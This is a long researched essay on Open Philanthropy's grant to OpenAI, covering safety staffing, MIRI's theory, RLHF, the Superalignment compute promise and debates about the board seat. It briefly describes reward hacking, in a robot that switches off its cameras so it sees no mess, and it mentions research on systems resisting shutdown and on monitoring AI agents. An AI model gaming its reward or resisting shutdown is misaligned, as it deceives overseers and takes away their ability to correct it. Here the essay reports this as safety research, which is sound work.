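Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team at about the same time. According to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026), he had enjoyed the work, and he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI because he thought the stakes were so high. At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises during training and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

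The departures show that pay does not decide where every safety researcher works. They are much weaker evidence about the typical researcher, because newspapers report on people who give up money to issue a warning and ignore those who stay. The two people who joined METR are also few compared with the 85 or more who worked on safety at the three labs.

Benton and Engels could leave partly because the companies gave METR access to their models, so researchers no longer needed a job at a lab to work on frontier models. This fits the view that researchers go where they can get access. If independent organisations can study the most advanced models, fewer researchers will feel they have to join the companies.

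With the money it recently raised from donors, METR could offer experienced lab researchers secure jobs. Philanthropy can move people out of labs as well as into them, and a donor who wanted more independent researchers could get them by funding good jobs elsewhere.

### How much can the grant explain?

OpenAI could have hired many safety researchers with the grant. At the flat $300,000 a year that AI Impacts assumed for a researcher in industry, each $10 million instalment would have paid 33 researchers for a year. OpenAI had 10 in the 2022 count, two years after the last instalment would have run out. It evidently spent most of the money on other work. The number of safety researchers it employed probably depended more on what its leaders wanted and how many good candidates it could find than on the grant.

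The grant could still have worked by making safety research more respectable. That effect would have spread to other labs, so comparing OpenAI with DeepMind would miss part of it. But the field was still not fully respectable in 2024, when Fortune noted that prominent researchers including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered its warnings overblown. Interest in safety research also grew fastest after 2020, when language models began to improve dramatically. That progress probably gave most people who entered the field then a stronger reason to take AI seriously than a 2017 grant did.

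One defender of the grant on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the work of effective altruists at OpenAI had mattered far more than the $30 million. But he did not think the grant was why most of them worked there.

As a rough upper estimate, the grant might account for 15 of the three labs' 85 safety researchers in 2025, or 18%. This assumes that without it, a third of OpenAI's 15 researchers and a quarter of Anthropic's 40 would not have worked at any lab, the latter because they or the colleagues who recruited them had come through OpenAI. The true figure is probably much lower, since Amodei and Christiano were already at OpenAI and DeepMind built a team of similar size without a grant.

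Safety donors' investments in Anthropic probably had a larger effect. The company employed 40 of the 85, and it would probably have grown more slowly without that early money. But the investments don't account for all 40, because some of them would have done safety research at OpenAI or Google if Anthropic had not existed. Leike, for example, had already done so at both.

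## Did funding shift alignment research from theory to experiments?

When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety on a larger scale in 2016, MIRI's mathematical research was the best-known technical work on alignment. Within a few years, most of the attention had moved to experiments on trained models. Open Philanthropy funded both kinds of research, and it published its opinion of MIRI's theoretical work a few months before its grant to OpenAI.

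### How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's theory

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent results. MIRI sent four papers and an unpublished result called logical induction. One paper was about computer systems that reason about programs like themselves. The rest of the work was aimed at a general theory of logical uncertainty, which is about how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. For example, until a computer works out the trillionth digit of pi, one in ten is a reasonable guess for the probability that it is a 7.

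Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, shared the work of reviewing the papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

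The advisers found most of MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

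Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. This was still the largest grant MIRI had received, and MIRI (2016) planned to spend it on both its theoretical agenda and a new one focused on machine learning.

The review's obvious weakness was that all four advisers had just co-written a competing research agenda, so they had already decided that other problems deserved more attention. But Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. Open Philanthropy called its own judgement of the relevance of MIRI's agenda tentative.

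MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not MIRI had made progress. If so, a bad review was weak evidence against MIRI, but a funder also had no practical way to tell good theoretical work from bad.

A little over a year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* attributes the change largely to one very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. No outside reviewer had assessed logical induction in 2016. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by the time of the new grant, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

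Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after hearing its advisers' opinions, but it gave more money because it now saw a real chance that MIRI's unusual approach would turn out to be extremely valuable. One enthusiastic expert therefore helped to more than double MIRI's annual funding from Open Philanthropy, which shows how few people the funder could consult about this kind of theory.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

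The advisers' competing agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), appeared in June 2016. It described five ways a machine-learning system could cause accidents and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its cameras so that it sees no mess |
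| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone because it can't check with people often enough |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reported no new experiments but proposed some that researchers could begin immediately. One was to train a speech-recognition system that estimates when it is likely to be wrong, then test it on noisy recordings and unfamiliar accents. Amodei and colleagues contrasted this approach with MIRI's work, which they called more philosophical, and thought that discussing superintelligence could lead to needless speculation.

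The agenda that Amodei and colleagues set out still drew a good deal on theory. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise a robot for changing its surroundings, but a simple penalty would make it resist every change, including those made by people. The designer could instead compare the results of the robot's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Researchers have to define a harmless alternative before they can run a useful experiment. Amodei and colleagues credited an earlier, informal version of this problem to Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI.

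"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, who thanked Holden Karnofsky, Dewey and a third Open Philanthropy staff member for helpful discussions. Four of the six advised Open Philanthropy. The paper appeared nine months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, so that grant cannot have paid for it. Three of the authors worked at Google Brain. Christiano, then at Berkeley, received support from the research programme that Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded through the Future of Life Institute. According to Open Philanthropy, Amodei had sat on that programme's review panel, though nothing indicates that he assessed Christiano's application.

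### Learning from human preferences

A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tackled a version of the oversight problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, which programmers normally define in advance. The researchers replaced the programmed score with a model that predicted people's choices between clips of the system's behaviour. While the system practised to earn a higher predicted score, people compared new clips, each one or two seconds long, and an algorithm adjusted the model to fit all their choices so far. People could also call two clips equal or decline to compare them. The researchers used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

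The predictor gave each clip a total score. If the totals were a and b, it put the chance that a person would prefer the first clip at eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). Totals of 2 and 1, for instance, gave a 73% chance. If the person chose the second clip, the algorithm changed the predictor to give that choice a higher probability. The researchers usually trained three predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most.

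On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the system did. Results on seven Atari games were weaker, even with 5,500 comparisons. The system never got past the first level of Qbert, but in Enduro, a racing game, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

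People also had to give feedback throughout training. When the researchers used only comparisons collected at the beginning of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies.

A university could have afforded these experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage, so early work of this kind didn't depend on a frontier lab's computers. The labs did supply experienced researchers and engineers, and DeepMind supplied three of the six authors without any grant from Open Philanthropy.

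Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, so the grant did not create the agenda. The first instalment may have paid for some of the work, since he started the project after joining OpenAI full-time in 2017. The grant more plausibly helped the next stage, which began in 2018 when a larger OpenAI team started applying the method to language models. This required much more engineering, and Open Philanthropy was then one of the lab's main donors.

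### Did safer models also mean faster AI?

Companies began using the method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots. Some people in AI safety concluded that alignment researchers had helped the labs improve their products and so accelerated the technology they feared.

Two months after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems, such as that people might approve of an answer that looks good but is wrong. He argued that building a simple version of RLHF let researchers study such failures and try to fix them. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

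One critic replied that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He believed OpenAI could have had almost the same success by training it on examples of good conversations instead.

Christiano and the critic disagreed mainly about how good that substitute would have been. Christiano had seen only modest differences between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and its predecessor, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved so badly that he considered it commercially useless. Another participant had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. But the chatbot also repeated itself in ways that older models trained without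 RLHF did not, so its problems may have come from poor training rather than the lack of RLHF.

The two men's estimates of the harm were closer than their arguments suggested. The critic put total annual investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano could accept that. He estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic thought 8 to 16 weeks was more likely. Both estimates were guesses about ChatGPT as a whole, not RLHF alone.

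Another commenter argued that if other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work didn't benefit alignment either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters. He was right, but this also applies to the harm, because if his work gave safety researchers the method a year early, the companies got it a year early too.

Christiano conceded that much of the follow-up research could have waited. He had expected more advanced techniques, such as AI systems debating each other in front of a human judge, to work on much smaller models than they did. He also thought critics had a stronger case against safety researchers helping to train language models at all. This criticism rarely applies to theoretical work, since few customers would pay for results such as a better theory of logical uncertainty.

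### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made its largest public commitment to alignment research in July 2023, almost four years after Open Philanthropy's last instalment. The company created a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it at a vast scale.

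In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" limited the promise considerably, because they excluded any computing power secured later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, it was promising 20 units in total, or five a year if spread evenly. If it used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the team's share would fall from 5% to about 0.6% by the fourth.

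It was still a large amount for alignment research. Leike said 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team anything close to the promised 20% of its computing power, according to six unnamed people cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). One said the company had not explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth. Managers also routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets.

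Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike publicly supported part of their account when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew later relayed a New Yorker report that the team received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. Under the loosest reading of the promise, OpenAI might still have kept it by making up the difference in the fourth year, but it disbanded the team after ten months.

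Five sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work, and the team lost the only member influential enough to win arguments over computing. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. Either way, the team depended on the goodwill of executives who also had products to launch, and no outside funder could make OpenAI keep its promise.

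OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, viewed the change more favourably, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside a model's developers may find it easier to change the model, but they may also spend more time on the next release and less on problems that are years away.

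Replying to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman emphasised rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical approaches to controlling future ones. Labs now do a good deal of practical safety work. For example, Anthropic monitors its own AI agents with a system that METR partly tested in 2026.

The Superalignment team also ran experiments. In December 2023 it published tests of whether a weaker model could control a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. Its closure therefore set back long-term experimental research and was not a case of experiments displacing theory.

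### What the funders changed

The OpenAI grant did not start the move towards experiments, because Christiano's idea and "Concrete Problems" both came first. MIRI had also announced a machine-learning agenda in May 2016, before it received anything from Open Philanthropy. Deep learning's rapid progress is a better explanation, because it gave researchers systems to test their ideas on.

Open Philanthropy mostly followed its advisers. Amodei and Christiano helped it assess MIRI, wrote much of the experimental agenda and were working at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the 2017 grant. Its staff shared the two advisers' view that safety research would probably work best close to cutting-edge machine learning. The staff even counted it in MIRI's favour that the institute generally didn't draw researchers away from places where they might do more good, such as top AI labs.

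Open Philanthropy's funding then reinforced the shift. Besides funding OpenAI, it told MIRI in 2016 that impressive results from MIRI's machine-learning agenda could help it win renewed support. The same year, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, 11 times MIRI's grant. But that grant did not only favor experiments, since Berkeley researchers had developed a mathematical account of how a robot can learn a person's goals. Christiano and colleagues described their own method as a special case of that account.

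The clearest funding loss for theory was the $1 million a year that Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI in 2016 but withheld. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of that year, so adding four to six would have been a large expansion. The 2017 grant, worth $1.25 million a year, made up most of the difference. Open Philanthropy then recommended $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Its general support for MIRI from 2016 to 2020 totaled about $14.6 million, almost half the size of the OpenAI grant, so it did not leave the institute short of money.

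Theoretical research lost more standing than funding. It no longer set the field's agenda, and the labs were better known and offered ambitious researchers larger teams. But experimenters continued to study many of the questions theorists had worked on, including how to stop a system from gaming its score or resisting shutdown. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Open Philanthropy later funded the non-profit he founded.

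## How critics and funders have judged the OpenAI bet

Most people who have judged Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did so years later. They argued mainly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum between 2022 and 2024, while OpenAI released ChatGPT, dismissed and reinstated Altman, and lost several well-known safety researchers. Their verdicts often followed their opinion of the company. But even if OpenAI has done great harm, the grant might not have added to it and might have slightly reduced it.

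### Did the money speed OpenAI up?

The most serious charge is that the grant brought dangerous AI closer. One participant in the forum discussion of OpenAI's board seat explained the reasoning without claiming to share it. If Open Philanthropy had kept its money, OpenAI would have had to accept worse terms from someone else or manage with less, and either could have slowed its research and perhaps the whole field. The board seat also seemed like a large concession to the participant, who wondered why OpenAI would make it if it had better alternatives.

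Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, replied to this himself after rereading some of the messages from around 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. The earlier recollections of Altman's relaxed attitude to the grant and Karnofsky's work on the board were also his. He thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. Most likely, he thought, it would have run short of money sooner, and so would have held its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit subsidiary earlier. Alternatively, the other early donors might have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down and doubted that it had sped AI up.

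Another participant objected that OpenAI might not have been ready for investors any sooner. Frontier research is unpredictable, and a lab that runs out of money before it has an impressive result may never get the next investment. The participant compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of winning, so a lab with more money gets more draws.

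Donors gave OpenAI about $97 million from 2016 to 2018, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a summary of its tax returns. Open Philanthropy gave $20 million of that. At the participant's invented odds, $97 million would give a 62% chance of at least one winner, compared with 54% for the $77 million from other donors. If OpenAI had received the $1 billion its founders announced, the same $20 million would have made almost no difference to that chance.

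Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He argued that when its money ran low, OpenAI would have needed only $30 million, at any valuation, to keep going until it had a better model. A result much less impressive than one worth $1 billion to Microsoft might have secured that. He had seen many funding rounds as a director of the AI company Vicarious, where, he wrote, raising money took an investor who was excited by the story and some smaller milestones. OpenAI could also, in theory, have drawn on its founding donors' pledges.

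The pledges are the weakest part of his reply, because most of that money never arrived. OpenAI also raised only about half of what it sought in 2018, even with Open Philanthropy's help. But it was asking for donations then, whereas in Moskovitz's scenario it turns early to investors, who might have been easier to persuade because they could hope for a profit.

OpenAI's accounts show how much it depended on the grant. Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes. The last column assumes that nothing else would have changed.

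| Year | OpenAI's spending | One $10 million instalment as a share of it | Net assets at the end of the year | Net assets without the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | – | $2.6 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | 35% | $7.1 million | –$2.9 million |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | 19% | $2.2 million | –$17.8 million |

Without the grant, OpenAI would have had to find other money or spend less in both years. It could hardly have saved $10 million on overheads, because its 2017 tax return, *Form 990 (2017)*, lists 99% of its spending as programme costs.

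The two instalments would have covered less than five months of OpenAI's spending at its 2018 rate of about $4.3 million a month. A reasonable guess is that without them, OpenAI would have needed new money that much earlier. It would also have had less to show investors. One forum commenter recalled that OpenAI's game-playing systems in 2018 and 2019 were remarkable research but commercially worthless, and that its first language models had produced only some interesting results.

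The last instalment, $10 million, probably did little to speed up OpenAI's work. It came in 2019, the year Microsoft invested $1 billion, and the non-profit ended every year from then until 2024 with at least $14 million in net assets. Some of those assets may have been money it had put into the subsidiary, so the $10 million may still have been spent.

Moskovitz's position that the grant had basically no effect on speed is therefore hard to accept for 2017 and 2018, when it paid for so much of OpenAI's work. But the critics' charge is also easy to overstate. Losing five months of funding would not necessarily have set OpenAI back five months, and any delay there would have slowed the whole field by less, since DeepMind and Google Brain were working on similar problems with much more money.

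### The value of an endorsement

In 2024 a critic on LessWrong argued that the grant had been so obviously bad from the start that people should think much less of everyone involved in making it. One of his reasons was that it let OpenAI "safety-wash" its products, or use a connection with safety-minded people to make them look safer than they were, though he was unsure how much this had mattered. He also thought, from what he had seen at conferences and on job boards, that the relationship had led people to work at OpenAI. Another participant said that having an effective altruist on the board made OpenAI look trustworthy, and blamed the grant's supporters for misleading people about how public-spirited it was likely to be.

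Ben Hoffman warned in 2017 that newcomers would take Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as a recommendation. By 2023 even a strong defender of the grant, who thought it was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, said this implicit endorsement was the main drawback he could imagine. He guessed that effective altruists who joined OpenAI had still done more good than harm, because they gained influence and did safety work. But he also estimated that people with effective altruist motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, a larger effect than most people he talked to believed. A sceptic replied that if this estimate was close to right, the grant looked even worse.

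The sceptic's conclusion depends on how many of those people the grant recruited, and the defender did not think it had recruited most of them. If the grant accounted for a twentieth of a one-year speed-up, for example, it brought powerful AI forward by about 18 days, and if it accounted for none, the speed-up is no argument against it.

Salaries offer another way to compare the value of the endorsement with that of the money. OpenAI spent about $14.6 million on salaries in 2017, when it had roughly 55 staff, or about $270,000 each. At that rate, $30 million would pay one employee for a little over 110 years. The endorsement would have been worth more to OpenAI than the money if it persuaded 40 people who would otherwise have stayed away to work there for three years each. That seems unlikely for a lab with famous founders and high salaries, but a few exceptional researchers could have mattered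 as much as 40 ordinary ones. Nobody has asked OpenAI's early staff whether the grant affected their decision to join.

### Was the mistake to let the seat go?

Some people accept the original decision but blame Open Philanthropy for what happened afterwards. One of them wrote in 2024 that $30 million still did not look like such a bad deal for a board seat at what became the leading AI company, which was under a novel form of non-profit control. On this view, losing the seat destroyed the deal's value. About half of OpenAI's directors seemed to be on the side of AI safety at the start of 2023, but none did a year later. The writer was surprised that nobody had fought harder to keep what was probably one of the safety community's most important assets.

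Few people noticed when Open Philanthropy's right to a seat on OpenAI's board expired after three years. In 2021, forum users worked out from OpenAI's website that Karnofsky had left the board. One called this "pretty wild", since his seat had been a major condition of the grant. Another commenter later had to contact Open Philanthropy to confirm that it no longer controlled a seat.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy could have asked for the right to name Karnofsky's successors for as long as the non-profit controlled the lab. It was funding about a third of OpenAI's spending that year and never had as much bargaining power again. Altman might have refused. If Moskovitz is right that Altman would not have minded losing the grant, Open Philanthropy had less bargaining power than the accounts suggest.

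A permanent board seat would still have carried only one vote. In November 2023 the directors who dismissed Altman had a majority, and the staff and Microsoft defeated them anyway. The staff's large financial interest in the business originated with the for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI created in 2019, when Karnofsky was still a director. If the partnership failed at one particular moment, the creation of that subsidiary is a more likely one than his departure from the board. Hardly anyone saw the danger then. The commenter who remembered OpenAI's early results thought a valuation above $90 billion within a few years would have sounded insane, so nobody was asking what would happen if employees' holdings grew to $10 million each.

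The 2024 critic called the seat's effect on OpenAI's governance underwhelming because the board had been unable to remove Altman. Another participant replied that after the dismissal, bettors on prediction markets had thought it plausible that Altman would stay out, and that nobody would have called the effect underwhelming if he had. The critic said this had changed his view slightly, but he thought Open Philanthropy had known far more about OpenAI than the bettors had.

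It is fair to give the grant some credit for nearly succeeding. But the dismissal counts in its favour only to the extent that the grant put the directors responsible on the board, and Toner's is the only appointment it might explain.

### Confidentiality and deference

After the board's defeat, one forum commenter accused effective altruists of trying to "play politics" with Altman. The commenter wrote that they had backed him with money and credibility before they had good reason to trust him, and had generally avoided criticising OpenAI. Toner had even apologised for mild criticism in an academic paper. The commenter also complained that the insiders who could best explain what had happened had chosen, or promised, not to talk.

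Some of that silence came with the board seat, because directors must keep an organisation's secrets. Open Philanthropy had published its reasons for the grant at length, but it could not publish the results of the influence it had chosen to seek through the board.

OpenAI also used non-disparagement agreements, in which departing staff promise not to criticise the company. When someone raised these with Karnofsky in 2022, he replied that he did not know whether OpenAI used them and had not signed one. Critics thought he should have found out, either from his contacts or through the director who had once worked for him. He had no authority at OpenAI by then, but he had been a director while Anthropic's founders were leaving, and could have asked at that time to see the agreement the company gave departing staff.

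One participant in the 2024 argument suspected that Dario Amodei and Christiano had both signed such agreements when they left OpenAI. If the agreements had kept them from saying what they thought, donors who relied on their opinions might have misjudged the company. The participant offered no evidence that either man had signed, and did not believe that donors had actually misjudged OpenAI for this reason. Such an agreement would do more harm when donors defer to a few advisers, because a funder with many independent sources loses little when two of them cannot speak.

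Deference could also keep people quiet without any legal agreement. Another participant, who was new to the field in 2017, would probably have disliked the grant by instinct. But they would not have said so with much conviction, because they would have assumed that respected, more experienced people had subtle reasons they could not share. The participant now thought everyone should state their opinions more often, partly so that others could later check who had been right.

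That testimony is more convincing than the claim that nobody was allowed to object, since Hoffman published his criticism within months of the grant. Another forum user faulted the quality of the criticism, saying that effective altruists tended either to flatter OpenAI or to condemn it, and rarely discussed its technical plans for alignment in detail.

The critic who started the 2024 argument wanted outsiders to reassess every major decision that Karnofsky and Christiano had been involved in. One opponent called this scapegoating. Engineers and hospitals often investigate failures without blaming individuals, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes, and an inquiry into the grant would need the cooperation of those who made it. Another participant replied that such inquiries work inside an organisation whose head can order one, and asked who Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable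 to. Open Philanthropy has an accountable head and a board. But its principal donors helped decide on the grant, and its chief executive at the time held the OpenAI board seat, so outsiders would have trusted an inquiry only if the investigator came from elsewhere.

### What the funders have said

Open Philanthropy had promised to review the grant in depth when it ended in 2020. Magnuson (2022), in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, reported that he had searched Open Philanthropy's website and the forum and found no such review. The grants database showed no later grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a review since. It had promised only to conduct one, not to publish it, and the review's stated purpose was to decide whether to renew the grant, which OpenAI hardly needed once it had Microsoft's money. But without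 a published review, the public has only scattered remarks by the people who made or paid for the grant.

Karnofsky gave the fullest of these when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview published in January 2023. They probably recorded it before FTX collapsed in November 2022, because Karnofsky mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried as a current donor. That would also put it before ChatGPT's release at the end of that month.

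He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, which he called bad but not the only consideration. He said OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and that it probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He considered the grant separately from the company. Much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he thought that had brought benefits.

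The published transcript garbles his overall verdict. In it, he says he does not look back on the grant as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". He may have meant that it was neither. More likely the "don't" is a slip, because he had just defended the grant, and his next sentence, beginning "But certainly", turned to things that had not worked out. The sentence is ungrammatical as published, so it is poor evidence that he regretted the grant.

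In the same interview, Karnofsky described his job as finding 10 things to try and letting nine fail embarrassingly, in case the tenth succeeded enough to make up for them. This is a sensible way to fund research, where a failure usually wastes only money. It is riskier with a frontier lab, because a failed attempt to influence the company can leave it richer and better respected. Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy tried hard to understand such drawbacks before a big decision. Its published case for the grant did not mention the possibility of speeding up AI, though Open Philanthropy also said there that its full thinking would be too difficult to explain.

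After joining Anthropic, Karnofsky told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that safety work, once mostly theorising and persuasion, now offered plenty of well-defined tasks, and he listed 39 projects he would like to see happen. His choice of employer suggests that he still believes in working on safety from inside a lab. Working for a competitor gives him no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, but he gave his favourable verdict before he took the job, when the grant was still one of his own biggest decisions.

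Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy before joining METR, reportedly agreed with him. A forum participant remembered her saying that the grant had led to positive changes and had not been a bad decision in retrospect, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing the changes. This account relies on one person's memory and gives no examples to check.

Speaking to Forbes India in late 2025, Cari Tuna compared AI to nuclear power, which she said America had "essentially regulated out of existence" after early accidents that more thoughtful rules might have prevented. She also described "immense competitive pressure" to develop AI as quickly as possible, and said that managing the risks required coordination between companies and between countries. She was not judging the OpenAI grant in these remarks. But if competition is the problem, supporting two competitors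 needs a strong justification, and hers would presumably be that both labs seemed unusually serious about safety when the couple backed them.

All of these people helped make the grant, funded it or worked for the organisation that recommended it. But they also know things about Karnofsky's time on the board that their critics don't, so their approval deserves some weight. It would deserve more if any of them could name one decision OpenAI made differently because he was there.

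### The same facts, opposite verdicts

Opinions on the forum changed with the news. In July 2023, when OpenAI promised computing power to its short-lived Superalignment team, one participant wrote that the grant had now proved worthwhile, at least at first sight.

On 18 November 2023, the day after the board dismissed Altman, a participant in a discussion of the OpenAI bet wrote that, as of 5:36 p.m. Pacific time, it "still seems like a good bet". He worried that Altman and Brockman might start a less careful lab, or that they might return to OpenAI and remove the safety-focused directors. The second happened within days. In the same discussion, someone wrote of "a sense of doom" and saw a substantial chance that "this decision" had been a major blunder and a smaller chance that it was one of the best ever made. Another reader asked whether "this decision" meant the 2017 grant or the dismissal.

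Neither event settles whether Open Philanthropy decided well with what it knew in 2017, since a good bet can lose. The 2024 critic needed to show that a careful person would have foreseen the outcome. He argued that companies rarely turn down huge profits, so OpenAI was always likely to put profit ahead of safety. One opponent replied that OpenAI's bad behaviour did not prove the grant had been an obvious mistake, and that the critic had made a provocative claim without explaining it properly. The critic agreed that the second point was fair.

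He also estimated that $30 million could have funded an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade at MIRI's 2017 budget, or paid for Super Bowl advertisements about AI safety for three to five years. But the OpenAI grant did not necessarily displace other spending, so any harm it did matters more than these alternatives. Karnofsky told Patel that he was not sure what Open Philanthropy would do even with the money it already had, and Moskovitz wrote after FTX's collapse that Open Philanthropy had not spent its full theoretical budget the year before.

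People who agree on what the grant did can still disagree about how harmful it was to speed up AI development. In 2023 a keen defender of the grant wrote that it would have been "an amazingly good trade" if it had made the race to build AI 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, though he thought the real speed-up was far larger. A sceptic said his instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than a 5% gain in focus would do good, but he was so unsure that a decent argument could change his mind. Over ten years, a 0.001% speed-up amounts to less than an hour and a 0.1% speed-up to a little under four days.

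Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defender and a critic of the grant both accept that it brought dangerous AI forward by four days and made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. To judge the grant, each has to estimate how much one lost day raises the risk that AI kills everyone and how much OpenAI's greater focus lowers it. The net change in risk is four times the first estimate minus the second.

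| | Defender | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk added by each lost day | 0.00025 percentage points | 0.001 percentage points |
| Risk added by four lost days | 0.001 points | 0.004 points |
| Risk removed by OpenAI's greater focus | 0.003 points | 0.001 points |
| Overall change in risk | 0.002 points lower | 0.003 points higher |
| Expected deaths, among 8 billion people | 160,000 fewer | 240,000 more |

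The defender concludes that the grant saved lives for less than $200 each, while the critic concludes that Open Philanthropy paid $30 million to cause an expected 240,000 deaths. They disagree by only a few thousandths of a percentage point, far less than anyone can measure.

Better information about the grant would help settle the disagreement between the critic and the defender only if it changed the facts they both accept. If the minutes of OpenAI's board showed that Karnofsky had changed nothing, the defender would have no benefit to weigh against the four days and would have to agree with the critic. If they showed that he had persuaded OpenAI to start a large safety programme, the critic might still object that safety work inside a company racing to build AI is worth very little.
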